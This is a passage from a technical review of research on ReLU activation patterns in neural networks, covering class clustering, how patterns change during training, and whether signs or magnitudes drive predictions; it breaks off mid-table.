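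The results for single classes don't follow the broad categories closely. The two snakes separated slightly less well than the other pairs, but the two fish, tench and goldfish, did not. Jamil and colleagues suggest that on/off states may be too coarse to capture the small differences between two similar snakes. Alternatively, the network may confuse the two species, in which case its full activations would separate them no better. The researchers don't report the network's accuracy on these classes or run the same split on its full activations, so either explanation is possible.

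### Groups within a class and across classes

A class may also contain several groups, like the crossed and uncrossed 7s in the earlier invented example. Bäuerle and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering the real-valued activations of one layer at a time, rather than the on/off states. In convolutional layers, they usually averaged each channel over all positions, so that a feature's location in the image didn't matter. They then divided each channel by its largest absolute value and ran HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups without requiring the number of groups in advance.

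In the first layer of a small MNIST network, images of the digit 1 fell into three groups: upright, leaning left and leaning right. Other groups were broader than the labels. In a CIFAR-10 network, many dogs belonged to a group of assorted animals in the first layer and to a group of animal heads in the second. In ResNet-50, a photograph of a moving van belonged first to a group of objects in nature, then to a group of vehicles and finally to a group of moving vans. An early layer of Inception V3 grouped images by their artificial white backgrounds.

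Groups found by clustering activation values may not appear in the on/off patterns. For example, if upright and slanted 1s turn on the same neurons at different strengths, clustering the values can separate them even though their on/off patterns are identical. Averaging a channel over all its positions can also hide differences in on/off states.

The number of groups also depends on the data and settings. For the ImageNet networks, Bäuerle and colleagues usually used 1% of the training images, or about 12 per class, and required each group to have at least five images. Using more images generally produced more groups, and changing how the channels were summarised merged some groups and split others.

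Black and colleagues also clustered real values from a single position in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found groups for particular types of animal. In the same network, they used on/off states to compare classes. For pairs of images, they divided the Hamming distance between the patterns by the ordinary distance between the activations. This ratio was slightly lower for images of the same class. The difference grew towards the output and did not appear in an untrained network. This suggests that, for a given distance between activations, more neurons switch on or off between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The comparison doesn't reveal any groups smaller or larger than the classes.

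The clearest examples of images with different labels sharing an on/off pattern come from the narrow networks in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*. In the fifth layer of the 20-neuron MNIST network, an oddly written 7 shared its pattern with 45 images of a 1, and two unusual 2s shared a pattern with two unusual 3s. In the Fashion-MNIST network, one coat shared a pattern with 53 shirts, and two T-shirts, a shirt and a dress shared another. The paper attributes many of these cases to images that look unlike the rest of their class, so the patterns at this depth partly reflect appearance rather than label.

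Groups within a class probably exist too. In the fourth layer of the 100-neuron MNIST networks, about 80 patterns each covered at least 100 training images, or around eight per digit. In the tenth layer, 32 patterns did. No two digits shared a pattern in these networks, so the images that share a common pattern form a subgroup of one digit. The subgroups might be styles of handwriting, like the leaning 1s that Bäuerle and colleagues found, but the study includes no comparison of the images in them. The images in two subgroups might also hardly differ, and be separated only because one neuron is close to its threshold.

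A better test would define the subgroups before looking at the patterns. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, propose a score for such a test on brain scans. The score is higher when the scans nearest to a given scan in Hamming distance show the same variety of a disease. The nearest scan counts for 1/2, and each one after it counts half as much as the one before. For example, if the first and third of three neighbours belong to the right subgroup, the score is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, out of a possible 0.875. Each bit in their binary codes records whether a neuron's value falls in a range that is typical for the class, not whether a ReLU is active. The same score would work for ReLU patterns, for example with upright and leaning 1s as the subgroups.

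### Evidence from text

There is much less evidence for text than for images, because none of these studies measures whether a text classifier's on/off patterns group by label. The 2023 survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* still described the role of feed-forward layers, which contain a transformer's ReLU or GELU neurons, as underexplored.

*Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models* (2019) studies text classifiers, but uses real values rather than on/off patterns. It further trains BERT, an early transformer language model, to classify film reviews by sentiment, news by topic and encyclopaedia entries by type. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) looks for neurons linked to emotions and rhetorical devices in a larger language model. Black and colleagues use GPT-2 small, as does Balogh (2026) in *The Discrete Charm of the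 MLP*. That model predicts the next token and has no class labels.

| Study | Text | Layer | Treatment of tokens | Values | What the neurons or groups follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models* | Film reviews (IMDB), news (AG-news), encyclopaedia entries (DBpedia) | The embedding used for classification | Only the special token that represents the whole text | Real | The label |
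| *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* | Sentences labelled by emotion or rhetorical device | All feed-forward layers | On states counted over the sentences with each label | On/off | The label, which also serves to select the neurons |
| Black and colleagues | The Pile, a large mixed collection | Several feed-forward layers | Each token separately | On/off and real | Wording in early layers, often meaning in later ones |
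| Balogh | Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) | Mainly feed-forward layer 11 | Each token separately | On/off | Punctuation and grammar |

In the BERT classifier for film reviews, a single neuron of the embedding predicted sentiment as well as the whole embedding did, and about 7% of the neurons each reached an accuracy above 93%. Single neurons did less well on news topics and encyclopaedia entries. However, the neurons of this embedding don't pass through a ReLU. A neuron can separate two classes perfectly while remaining positive for both, and its on/off state would then be the same for both classes.

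*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* uses neurons' on/off states. It counts how often each neuron is on for sentences with each label, converts that neuron's counts to proportions and calculates their entropy. Low entropy means the neuron is on mainly for one or a few labels. This can find specialised neurons, but it can't show that whole patterns group by emotion. A hundred such neurons among 10,000 can change the normalised Hamming distance between two patterns by at most 0.01, and unrelated differences in the other neurons could easily hide that change.

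Clusters of on/off patterns in GPT-2 suggest that early layers group inputs by wording and later layers group them by meaning. Black and colleagues found early-layer clusters such as "http" with "https", and a later-layer cluster that contained different words for groups of patients in medical trials. These are selected examples, and the study doesn't give the share of clusters in each layer that follow wording or meaning.

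Balogh studied individual neurons in GPT-2 small, counting a neuron as on if its output was above 0.1. In layer 11, seven neurons were on for most tokens. An eighth was on for 94.7% of tokens when all seven were off, but for only 0.5% when all seven were on. An untrained GPT-2 showed no such relationship. Among 1,000 random sets of eight neurons with similar on rates, the largest such difference was 53.5 percentage points.

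Balogh also emphasises that the eighth neuron is 93–98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven. This is the share of tokens that turn on only one of the two neurons, among those that turn on at least one, and it can be high even when the neurons are independent. In one of the pairs, the neurons are on for 11.3% and 78.3% of tokens. If they were independent, the figure would be about 89%, compared with the observed 95.7%.

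Balogh labels three of the common neurons as related to punctuation, subordinate clauses and content words, based on the tokens that activate them most strongly. No one has independently checked these labels. If they are accurate, they indicate that similar patterns in this layer reflect a token's grammatical role more than the text's topic.

A test on a text classifier would need one pattern per text. This could come from the token that represents the whole text, or it could record the fraction of tokens for which each neuron is on. The test would also need texts whose labels vary independently of topic and wording. For example, "The acting is wonderful" and "The acting is dreadful" share a topic and most of their words but have opposite labels. "This soup tastes superb" shares only the label with the first sentence. If the patterns follow sentiment, the first sentence's pattern should be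 closer to the third's than to the second's.

### Concepts that merely accompany a label

In a late block of ResNet-50 V2, Bäuerle and colleagues found a group of images of people holding fish. They then looked at the ImageNet training images of tench and found that almost all of them showed a person holding the fish. They warn that the network may have learned the context instead of the fish.

A feature shared by many inputs with similar activation patterns is evidence of a separate concept only if it is more common in that group than in the class as a whole. Suppose that 90% of tench photographs show a person and that the neurons respond only to the fish. About 90% of the images in a group of tench images with similar patterns will still show a person. Someone looking only at the group could easily conclude that the network represents "people holding fish", although the people are there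 only because of how the photographs were taken.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose 90 of 100 tench photographs and five of 100 goldfish photographs include a person. If the on/off patterns depended only on whether a person was present, splitting them into two groups would place 90 tench and 95 goldfish correctly, an accuracy of 92.5%, even if no neuron responded to fish. A similar problem could affect the results of Jamil and colleagues, who used tench in several comparisons. The presence of people can't easily explain their 99% accuracy for fish against snakes, since goldfish are rarely photographed in someone's hands, but water or another typical background might.

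Names for groups need similar caution. Bäuerle and colleagues showed some of their groups to eight machine-learning practitioners, who mostly agreed on names for them. This agreement shows that the images in a group share something visible, but, as they acknowledge, the network may be responding to something else. Some agreement can also arise by chance. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so about 8% of random groups of five images would contain only animals.

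Photographs in which the concept and the label do not occur together can distinguish these explanations. For the tench, this requires photographs of the fish in water and of people holding other things, as well as the usual ones of people holding tench. If the pattern for a held tench is closer to the pattern for a tench in water than to the pattern for a person holding something else, the patterns mainly follow the fish. If the reverse is true, they mainly follow the person or the pose. The backgrounds would also have to be matched, or similarity caused by water could be mistaken for similarity caused by the fish.

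## How the grouping forms during training

Ordinary training changes a neuron's on/off state for an input only indirectly, when an update to the weights and biases moves the neuron's pre-activation for that input across zero. Any grouping by class that training adds is therefore a by-product of updates that reduce the error on the labels.

### What one update does

Take a network with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, one hidden layer and no biases. Its score for an input x is

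f(x) = v₁ max(w₁ · x, 0) + … + vₘ max(wₘ · x, 0),

where wⱼ contains the weights into neuron j and vⱼ is the weight from that neuron to the output. A positive score predicts class +1. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the error. With the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), one step changes wⱼ by

Δwⱼ = η vⱼ Σ rᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where rᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢ f(xᵢ))).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The sum includes only the inputs for which neuron j is on, because a tiny change in wⱼ leaves the neuron's output at zero for the others. The factor rᵢ is near 1 for a badly misclassified input, 1/2 for a score of zero, and near 0 for an input that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. The sign of each contribution is the sign of vⱼyᵢ, so a neuron with a positive output weight moves towards the class +1 inputs that turn it on and away from the class −1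 inputs that turn it on. A neuron with a negative output weight does the opposite.

The step also affects inputs that contributed nothing to it. For any input x, the pre-activation changes by

Δzⱼ(x) = η vⱼ Σ rᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

which depends on how similar x is to the contributing inputs.

For example, let A = (2, 1) and B = (0, 2) belong to class +1, and C = (1, −3) to class −1. Two neurons start with the same weights, (0.2, −0.1), but have output weights of +1 and −1. Their outputs cancel, so every score is zero and every r is 1/2. Both neurons are on for A and C and off for B. With η = 0.2, the first neuron's weights change by 0.1(A − C) = (0.1, 0.4), and the second neuron's by the opposite amount.

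| Input | Class | Pre-activation before, both neurons | Neuron 1 after | Neuron 2 after | Pattern before | Pattern after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 11 | 10 |
| B | +1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 00 | 10 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 11 | 01 |

The Hamming distance between A and B falls from 2 to 0, while the distance between A and C rises from 0 to 2. B did not affect the step, but it resembles A and points away from C, so it ends up with A's pattern.

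The outcome depends on where the inputs lie. If C were at (2, 0), much closer to A, the effects of A and C on C's pre-activation would cancel exactly, and no state would flip for any of the three inputs. A single step groups inputs by class only to the extent that inputs of the same class already resemble each other.

### A case with a proof

Under strong conditions, such steps lead to perfect class clustering. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023) prove this in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* for the network above, trained with infinitely small steps from very small initial weights. They assume that any two inputs form an acute angle if they are in the same class and an obtuse angle if they are not. Early in training, each neuron with a positive output weight either ends up on for every class +1 input and off for every class −1 input, or dies, meaning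 that it is off for every training input. The same happens to neurons with negative output weights, with the classes swapped. Each neuron's on/off states on the training inputs then stay the same for the rest of training.

The proof considers a neuron whose pre-activation for some input is zero. Because of the angles, every input that turns the neuron on pushes this pre-activation in the direction that suits the class of the input at zero. If the neuron has a positive output weight, a class +1 input that turns it on will therefore always keep doing so, and a class −1 input that has stopped turning it on will never do so again. Each of the n training inputs can then switch the neuron on or off at most once, so its activation pattern changes at most n times.

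Under the theorem, the training inputs end up with only two patterns, one per class. This is an extreme case, since in real networks nearly every input has its own whole-network pattern. The theorem also requires initial weights smaller than about e^(−n log n), ignoring constants, where n is the number of training inputs. For 100 inputs, that is about 10^−200.

The angle condition also fails for raw images, because vectors of non-negative pixel values never form an obtuse angle. Min and colleagues therefore subtracted the average image from MNIST 0s and 1s, and the condition then nearly held. They trained 50 neurons with initial weights of around 10^−6. The neurons lined up with their classes after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The alignment then weakened, perhaps because some neurons had to fit images of the other digit.

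The same obstacle arises in deeper layers. A second hidden layer receives ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so its inputs can't form obtuse angles either. At best, inputs from different classes are at right angles. Min and colleagues point out that when all inputs are at right angles to one another, a neuron ends up on for a whole class only if it was on for the whole class at the start.

### Deeper layers and groups within a class

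Davel and colleagues wrote out the update for a weight in any layer of a fully connected ReLU network. An input contributes only if the neurons at both ends of the weight are on for it. Its contribution is

η a Σ (product of the weights along path p) × (target − prediction at the end of p),

where a is the output of the earlier neuron. The sum runs over all paths from the later neuron to the output layer that pass only through neurons that are on.

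For a neuron in the last hidden layer, each path is a single output weight, so inputs of the same class with similar errors push the neuron in the same direction. In earlier layers, the direction also depends on which later neurons are on. Two images of a 7 can push the same neuron in opposite directions if they turn on different later neurons. Davel and colleagues conclude that each neuron's weights adapt to the set of inputs that turn it on. This follows from the formula, but it doesn't prove that these sets will match the classes, so the gradient account of class clustering is a heuristic in deep networks.

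An experiment on artificial data supports part of this explanation. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs (*Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*). Each input was a list of 500 noisy numbers containing one of 30 hidden motifs, and each motif belonged to one of two classes. In the neurons that most influenced the output, whether the loss pushed an input's activation up or down depended on the input's class throughout training, as the formula predicts.

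A neuron could also come to separate two motifs within one class, sometimes more strongly than it separated the two classes. In the class whose activations should have risen, motifs with high average pre-activations rose further, while those with low ones fell. From about the sixth epoch, some of the falling motifs moved in the same direction as the opposite class, even though their own inputs pushed them the other way.

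Peiffer and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. Once the network classifies most inputs correctly, the remaining loss comes mainly from difficult inputs, whose noise makes them resemble the other class. These inputs dominate the update and most affect motifs that seldom turn the neuron on, because few inputs with those motifs counteract them. The effect disappeared without the ReLU, with only one hidden neuron, or with less noise, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

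If different neurons respond to different motifs, a class may have several groups of patterns rather than one. The experiment tracked average pre-activations, not Hamming distances, so this remains untested.

### How quickly the patterns settle

Srivastava and colleagues recorded an MNIST run in which the flip rate between consecutive epochs (500 updates each, on batches of 100 images) started at about 0.2, fell below 0.05 after about three epochs, and kept falling. They describe a brief period in which images are assigned to sets of active neurons, followed by a long one in which training fine-tunes those sets.

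In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a flip rate of 0.05 still means that 50 bits per image change every epoch, so hardly any image keeps exactly the same pattern. The flip rate also doesn't count neurons that flip and then flip back within an epoch.

After every epoch, He et al. tested how well the patterns predicted class, though they didn't measure flips. In their small MLPs for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the accuracy of k-NN, K-means and logistic regression on the patterns rose with training time, even though nearly every MNIST image already had its own pattern before training. Accuracy followed a similar course when the patterns came from single layers of a CIFAR-10 network instead of the whole network.

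Davel and colleagues also looked within the first epoch. For each layer, they built a classifier from the share of each class's training images that turned each neuron on, treating the neurons as independent. In a Fashion-MNIST network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, the accuracy of these on/off classifiers rose more in the later layers than in the earlier ones, and in the later layers it eventually matched or slightly exceeded the network's own accuracy. Much of the learning had happened by the end of the first epoch. Class information therefore appears early, at about the stage when flips were most common in the MNIST run, though these were different networks.

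### Do patterns settle before weights?

In February 2026, Pérez-Corral and colleagues compared activation-pattern flips with weight changes in 18 combinations of network and dataset. After each batch, they computed the average absolute change in the weights and the flip rate on a small fixed set of validation inputs. They smoothed both curves, rescaled them to run from roughly 0 to 1, and averaged each over training. Their main result is the ratio of the weight average to the pattern average. A ratio above 1 means pattern changes were more concentrated early in training than weight changes.

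| Networks | Datasets | Combinations | Range of ratios | Mean ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | Adult, Breast Cancer, HAR, MNIST | 4 | 0.71–1.23 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional (LeNet5, AlexNet, ResNet34, EfficientNetB0) | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 7 | 1.12–3.6 | 2.5 |
| Text transformers (XLNet, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2) | SST-2, AG News, SQuAD, WikiText | 4 | 1.7–12 | 4.9 |
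| Vision transformers (ViT-B16, Swin, PyramidViT) | CIFAR-100, Food-101, TinyImageNet | 3 | 7.2–11 | 9.4 |

The mean over all 18 is 3.85, and the median is only 2.7. According to the abstract, pattern changes decay three times earlier than weight changes, but fully connected networks, which supply much of the evidence for class clustering, show almost no difference on average between the two. The MLP on MNIST was the only case in which the patterns settled more slowly than the weights, which Pérez-Corral and colleagues attribute to large fluctuations in the first batches.

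The ratio compares areas under curves, so it can't be read as a ratio of times. If the pattern curve drops to zero after a tenth of training while the weight curve stays at its maximum throughout, the ratio is 10, even though the weights never settle.

Something like this may have happened in the transformers. They all used the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each weight's step so that its size depends mostly on the learning rate rather than the size of the gradient. Because the learning rate was constant, the weights could keep moving by similar amounts even when there was little left to learn. In GPT-2, the weight curve averaged 0.97 and the pattern curve 0.08. The mean ratio was 4.9 for the 12 combinations trained with Adam or AdamW and 1.8 for the six trained with plain gradient steps or a momentum variant. The types of network also differed between these two groups, so the optimiser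 may not be the only reason for the gap.

Rescaling also hides how many bits were still flipping. The lowest flip rate in a run becomes roughly zero on the rescaled curve, whether it was 0.001% or 5%.

Pérez-Corral and colleagues also prove that, for almost all weights and inputs, a small enough change in the weights leaves an input's pattern unchanged. The result holds for untrained and trained networks alike and doesn't show when training steps will become small enough, so the evidence that patterns settle first is purely experimental.

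### Late layers and the learning rate

Convolutional networks can take much longer to settle. In *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021) trained several on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They treated the states of all channels at one image position as a pattern and counted how often each pattern occurred in the training set. To compare two points in training, they summed the smaller of each pattern's two counts and divided by the sum of the larger counts. The result is 1 if the counts are identical and 0 if no pattern occurs at both points.

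Most pattern changes happened in the first few steps, but after those steps the patterns were still far from their final state. The table shows how similar the patterns were to those at the end of training in a 20-layer network without residual connections. The learning rate dropped by a factor of ten at epoch 100.

| Part of the network | Channels | Before the cut | Soon after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
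| First block | 16 | About 50% | About 97% |
| Second block | 32 | About 17% | About 60% |
| Last block | 64 | 6–7% | About 30% |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the lower layers settle first. However, a pattern counts as different if even one bit has changed, which is more likely with 64 channels than with 16. If 3% of bits flipped at random in every block, and no altered pattern matched another, the similarities would be about 44%, 23% and 8%. The number of channels alone could therefore explain the order before the cut. The last block's similarity was also already 5–6% before training, so the measure may have been too close to its minimum to show how many bits were flipping.

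The order after the cut is more convincing, because a flip rate that gave 30% in the last block would give about 70% in the first, well below the observed 97%. Chance matches, which are more common with 16 channels, may still explain some of that difference.

The learning rate has a clearer effect. The similarity jumped within a few steps of the rate being cut, and in runs where the rate rose and fell repeatedly, the similarity was higher whenever the rate was low. So much of the late flipping seems to come from the step size.

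### Patterns that keep switching

In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (October 2026) showed that some images' activation patterns were still changing at every step at the end of training. They trained networks with 16 hidden neurons to distinguish 3s from 5s, using 256 MNIST images and 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.1. Every step used all the images, so random batches can't explain the changes. They trained both layers of one network and kept the output weights fixed in another. Both networks classified all the training images correctly.

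For each network, they displayed one 3 and one 5, chosen because their patterns had switched most often between steps 2,502 and 5,000. All four examples changed pattern at each of the last 149 transitions. But each moved among only 16 to 56 different patterns in that period, and three of the four had no pattern in the last 1,000 steps that hadn't occurred in the previous 4,000.

These examples don't show that the typical image was still switching. If only the two displayed images in a network were switching, and one neuron flipped each time, the flip rate over all 256 images would be 0.05% per step. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the actual average flip rate.

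Their simplified model shows how switching can continue after the classification is correct. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1. The two outer ones belong to one class and the middle one to the other, and the score is

f(x) = max(wx + b, 0) + max(−wx + b, 0) + g.

For the middle input, both pre-activations equal b. Late in training, if b is positive, both neurons are on for the middle input, and training on it lowers b. If b is zero or negative, both neurons are off for it, and training on the outer inputs raises b again. So b can keep crossing zero, which switches the middle input's pattern between 11 and 00. These flips barely affect the score because b is close to zero.

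### When few neurons switch

Chaudhari and Moura proved in November 2026 that the fraction of neurons that flip during training can become very small as the network gets wider. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons, and training changes only the hidden biases, leaving the weights at their random initial values. The output is divided by √m, which shrinks the gradient for each bias by the same factor, so over a fixed training time no bias moves by more than a constant divided by √m. A neuron can flip for an input only if its pre-activation started within about that distance of zero, which is true of a fraction of neurons proportional to 1/√m. With high probability, the number of flips per training input is therefore at most a constant times √m.

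Their experiment trained networks to predict a smooth function of five numbers from 30 training inputs, with squared error as the loss. As the number of neurons increased from 256 to 16,384, the number of flipped bits per training input rose from 32 to 231, while the fraction of bits that flipped fell from 12.5% to 1.4%. The task had no classes, so the experiment tests the flip rate but not class clustering.

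The studies of switching differ in what they trained and what they counted as a change:

| Study | What training changes | Learning rate | What counts as a change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Srivastava and colleagues | All weights and biases | Not stated | Bits that differ between consecutive epochs | 20%, then under 5% after about three epochs |
| Hartmann and colleagues | All weights and biases | Cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 | Any difference from the final patterns | Last block 6–7% similar until the first cut |
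| Pérez-Corral and colleagues | All weights and biases | Constant | Bits that differ between consecutive batches, rescaled | Earlier than weight changes in 17 of 18 cases |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Both layers, or the hidden layer only | Constant (0.1) | Any difference between consecutive steps, for selected images | A change at each of the last 149 transitions |
| Chaudhari and Moura | Hidden biases only | Constant | Bits that differ from the start of training | 12.5% with 256 neurons, 1.4% with 16,384 |

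The last two results are compatible. A neuron that flips back and forth for thousands of steps changes an image's pattern every time, but adds at most one bit to the distance from the starting pattern. The theorem is also about very wide networks and implies little about one with 16 neurons.

It is unclear how patterns could group by class when so few neurons switch. If 231 bits flip for each of two inputs, the distance between their patterns can change by at most 462 of 16,384 bits, or 2.8%. In a random layer, that corresponds to changing the angle between the inputs by about 5 degrees. With 256 neurons, the limit is 25%, or 45 degrees.

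A small change could still group the patterns. If all inputs started 60 degrees apart, the distances between their patterns would have a standard deviation of only about 60 bits in the widest network. Flips that consistently brought the patterns of same-class inputs a few hundred bits closer together would then give nearly every input neighbours of its own class. But in real data, the angles within a class usually vary by far more than 5 degrees. Most of the grouping in such a network would have to come from the inputs themselves, since even an untrained layer gives similar inputs similar patterns.

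Ordinary classifiers seem to reorganise their patterns much more than this. A fifth of the states changed between early epochs in the MNIST run, and Hartmann and colleagues found that convolutional networks without residual connections lost most of their initial patterns within a few steps. At the other extreme from the bias-only result, Min and colleagues proved that training from tiny weights can rearrange the state of every neuron.

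### Stability, grouping and accuracy

Patterns can be stable without grouping by class. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained 30 networks to tell 4s from 7s. In seven of them, every hidden neuron ended up off for every image. All the images then shared one pattern, which further training couldn't change, and the network couldn't distinguish the digits.

Grouping doesn't require complete stability either. If two classes differ in 200 of 1,000 bits and ten other bits keep flipping for each image, an image's nearest neighbours will still be from its own class. None of these studies reports both the flip rate and a measure of class clustering over the same training run, so it isn't known whether the grouping is complete by the time the flip rate falls. Recording flips, same-class distances and different-class distances at every epoch would answer this.

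It is harder to show that grouping causes accuracy. He and colleagues found that the patterns predicted class better as training went on, but the same updates also improve the network's predictions, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, the neurons lined up before the loss fell. That order doesn't establish causation either, because in their theory the network already classifies every training input correctly by the end of the alignment phase.

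The bias-only networks show that fitting the training data doesn't always require new patterns. With 16,384 neurons, the training loss fell to about 10^−7.5. The difference between the network's test predictions and those of a model that kept all the initial patterns fixed was only 1.5% of the total change during training. This was a small regression problem, and a classifier with many classes may behave differently. To test whether grouping affects a classifier's accuracy, one has to change the grouping deliberately, for example by penalising similar patterns within a class, and measure the accuracy again.

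## Whether on/off states or activation sizes carry the class

A class can be readable from activation patterns even if the network's decision depends on something else. For example, a neuron that is on only for cats can't affect the prediction if all its output weights are zero. Pattern k-NN shows only that the class is readable. To find out what the decision depends on, one has to change the on/off states or the magnitudes inside the network and check whether the prediction changes.

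### Reading the class from bits alone

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) ran an early test in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, using a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They replaced every positive output in one layer with 1, left the zeros unchanged, and trained a linear classifier on the result to recognise objects in PASCAL, a different set of photographs. They scored the classifier by mean average precision.

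| Layer | Full outputs | On/off states only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First convolutional | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Fifth convolutional | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| First fully connected | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Second fully connected | 74.1 | 73.7 |

Discarding the magnitudes barely lowered the score in the fully connected layers but lowered it by nearly a third in the first layer. About 87% of that layer's outputs were positive, so most of its on/off bits were the same and held little information.

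*SHADE* (2018) replaced the ReLUs in one layer of CIFAR-10 networks with a function that has only two possible outputs, then retrained the layers above. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.7% with the change in layer 56 and to 92.0% with it in layer 1. The largest loss in any network was 3.6 points. However, the function switched at the neuron's average positive pre-activation instead of at zero, so its two values aren't quite the neuron's on/off states.

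Both experiments fitted new weights to the on/off states. They show that the class can still be predicted after a layer's activation sizes are removed, but the original network may still have used those sizes.

### A class score in two parts

Göring and colleagues keep the network's own output weights. They write each neuron's output as S × M, where S is its sign (+1 or −1) and M is its magnitude. A ReLU neuron that is off has S = −1 and M = 0.

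The best guess of a neuron's magnitude from its sign alone, in the sense of having the smallest mean squared error, is its average magnitude over all inputs that give it that sign. For a ReLU neuron j, this is zero when the neuron is off and some average μⱼ when it is on. The score for class c is then exactly

Σ w_cj μⱼ + b_c + Σ w_cj (hⱼ − μⱼ),

where hⱼ is the neuron's actual output, w_cj is its output weight for class c, b_c is the bias, and both sums run over the neurons in the last hidden layer that are on. The pattern fixes everything except the last sum, which is the *residual*.

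Suppose three neurons output 1, 0.5 and 2 on average when they are on, and an input makes them output 1.3, 0 and 1.6. Neither class has a bias. Class A has weights of 2, −1 and 1, so its pattern-only score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and its residual is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. Class B has weights of 1, 3 and 1, so its pattern-only score is 3 and its residual is −0.1. Class A scores higher by 1 on the pattern alone and by 1.3 in the full network, so the activation sizes don't change the prediction.

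A classifier that uses just the pattern-only scores often agrees with the full network when the network is deep. Göring and colleagues measured this on SVHN test images for fully connected SiLU networks. With one hidden layer, the two agreed on fewer than 35% of images at any width. With 128 neurons per layer, agreement rose from about 50% at two layers to 85% at four. With six layers of at least 64 neurons, it was above 90%. The output layer therefore depends heavily on how an image's last-layer magnitudes differ from their averages in shallow networks, but only a little in these deeper ones.

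### A bound on disagreement

Göring and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the two classifiers can disagree. Suppose the full network assigns an input to class a. Its margin over another class c is the score for a minus the score for c, which splits into a pattern-only margin P_c and a residual R_c. Let r_c be the root mean square of R_c over all inputs that have the same last-layer pattern and the same predicted class. Then

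Z = the smallest value of |P_c|/r_c over all classes c other than a.

With C classes, the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree is at most

(C − 1) × the mean of 1/Z².

The proof has three steps:

1. If the pattern-only classifier prefers class c, then P_c is zero or negative. But the full margin, P_c + R_c, is positive, so R_c must be larger in size than P_c.
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a given value with probability at most its mean divided by that value. Applied to R_c², this gives a probability of at most r_c²/P_c², which is no more than 1/Z².
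3. Adding this up over the C − 1 other classes and averaging over all inputs gives the bound.

The proof assumes that scores never tie and that r_c is finite. With ten classes, a constant Z of 10 limits disagreement to 9%. A constant Z of 3 gives a limit of 100%, which is uninformative.

The definition of Z implies that any input with Z above 1 gets the same class from the pattern-only classifier and the network, which is a much stronger conclusion than the paper's. The inputs used to compute r_c all have the same pattern, so the pattern-only classifier gives them all the same class and disagrees with the network on all of them or none. If it disagrees, the residual is larger than the pattern-only margin for every one of them, which makes Z less than 1. A constant Z of 3 would therefore mean perfect agreement.

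Neither result can be checked directly, because nearly every image has its own pattern, which leaves no other images to average the residual over. Göring and colleagues instead estimate r_c from the variance of each neuron's magnitude, treating the neurons' deviations as uncorrelated. The theorem doesn't cover this estimate, but empirically the estimate tracks agreement well across 360 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the median estimate in some fully connected networks.

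| Neurons per layer | SiLU, 6 layers | SiLU, 12 layers | Tanh, 6 layers | Tanh, 12 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 5 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 7 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Width raises Z because the neurons' contributions to the pattern-only margin add up while their deviations partly cancel. If each of d neurons contributes 0.1 to the margin on average and has an independent deviation of typical size 1, the margin is 0.1d and the residual is about √d, so Z is 1 for 100 neurons and 10 for 10,000. Depth matters because width raises Z only if the average contribution is positive. In networks with one hidden layer, that average is close to zero, and Z stayed below 0.23 even with 4,096 neurons.

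By this argument, Z should grow with √d, increasing eightfold from 64 to 4,096 neurons. In the table, it only roughly doubles in the SiLU networks. One likely reason is that the deviations aren't independent. On SVHN, their average correlation reached about 0.6 in some networks with 512 or more neurons per layer.

The bound is also weak for residual networks, where a last-layer magnitude depends on what all the earlier blocks added. The average for a given sign therefore predicts the magnitude poorly and leaves a large residual. In tanh networks, the problem is instead that positive and negative outputs are about equally large, so their contributions to the pattern-only margin largely cancel.

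### Flipping signs and replacing magnitudes

For direct evidence of what the decision depends on, Göring and colleagues changed the outputs of trained networks in two ways. To disrupt the signs, they:

1. selected each neuron in every hidden layer with probability α;
2. multiplied the outputs of the selected neurons by −1;
3. let later layers compute their signs and magnitudes from the altered outputs.

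To disrupt the magnitudes, they:

1. ran the unmodified network and stored the sign of every neuron;
2. ran it again, replacing the magnitude of each selected neuron with the absolute value of a random draw from a standard Gaussian distribution;
3. let later layers compute new magnitudes but forced every neuron to keep its stored sign.

| Network | Activation function | Flipping 20% of signs | Replacing all magnitudes |
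| --- | --- | --- | --- |
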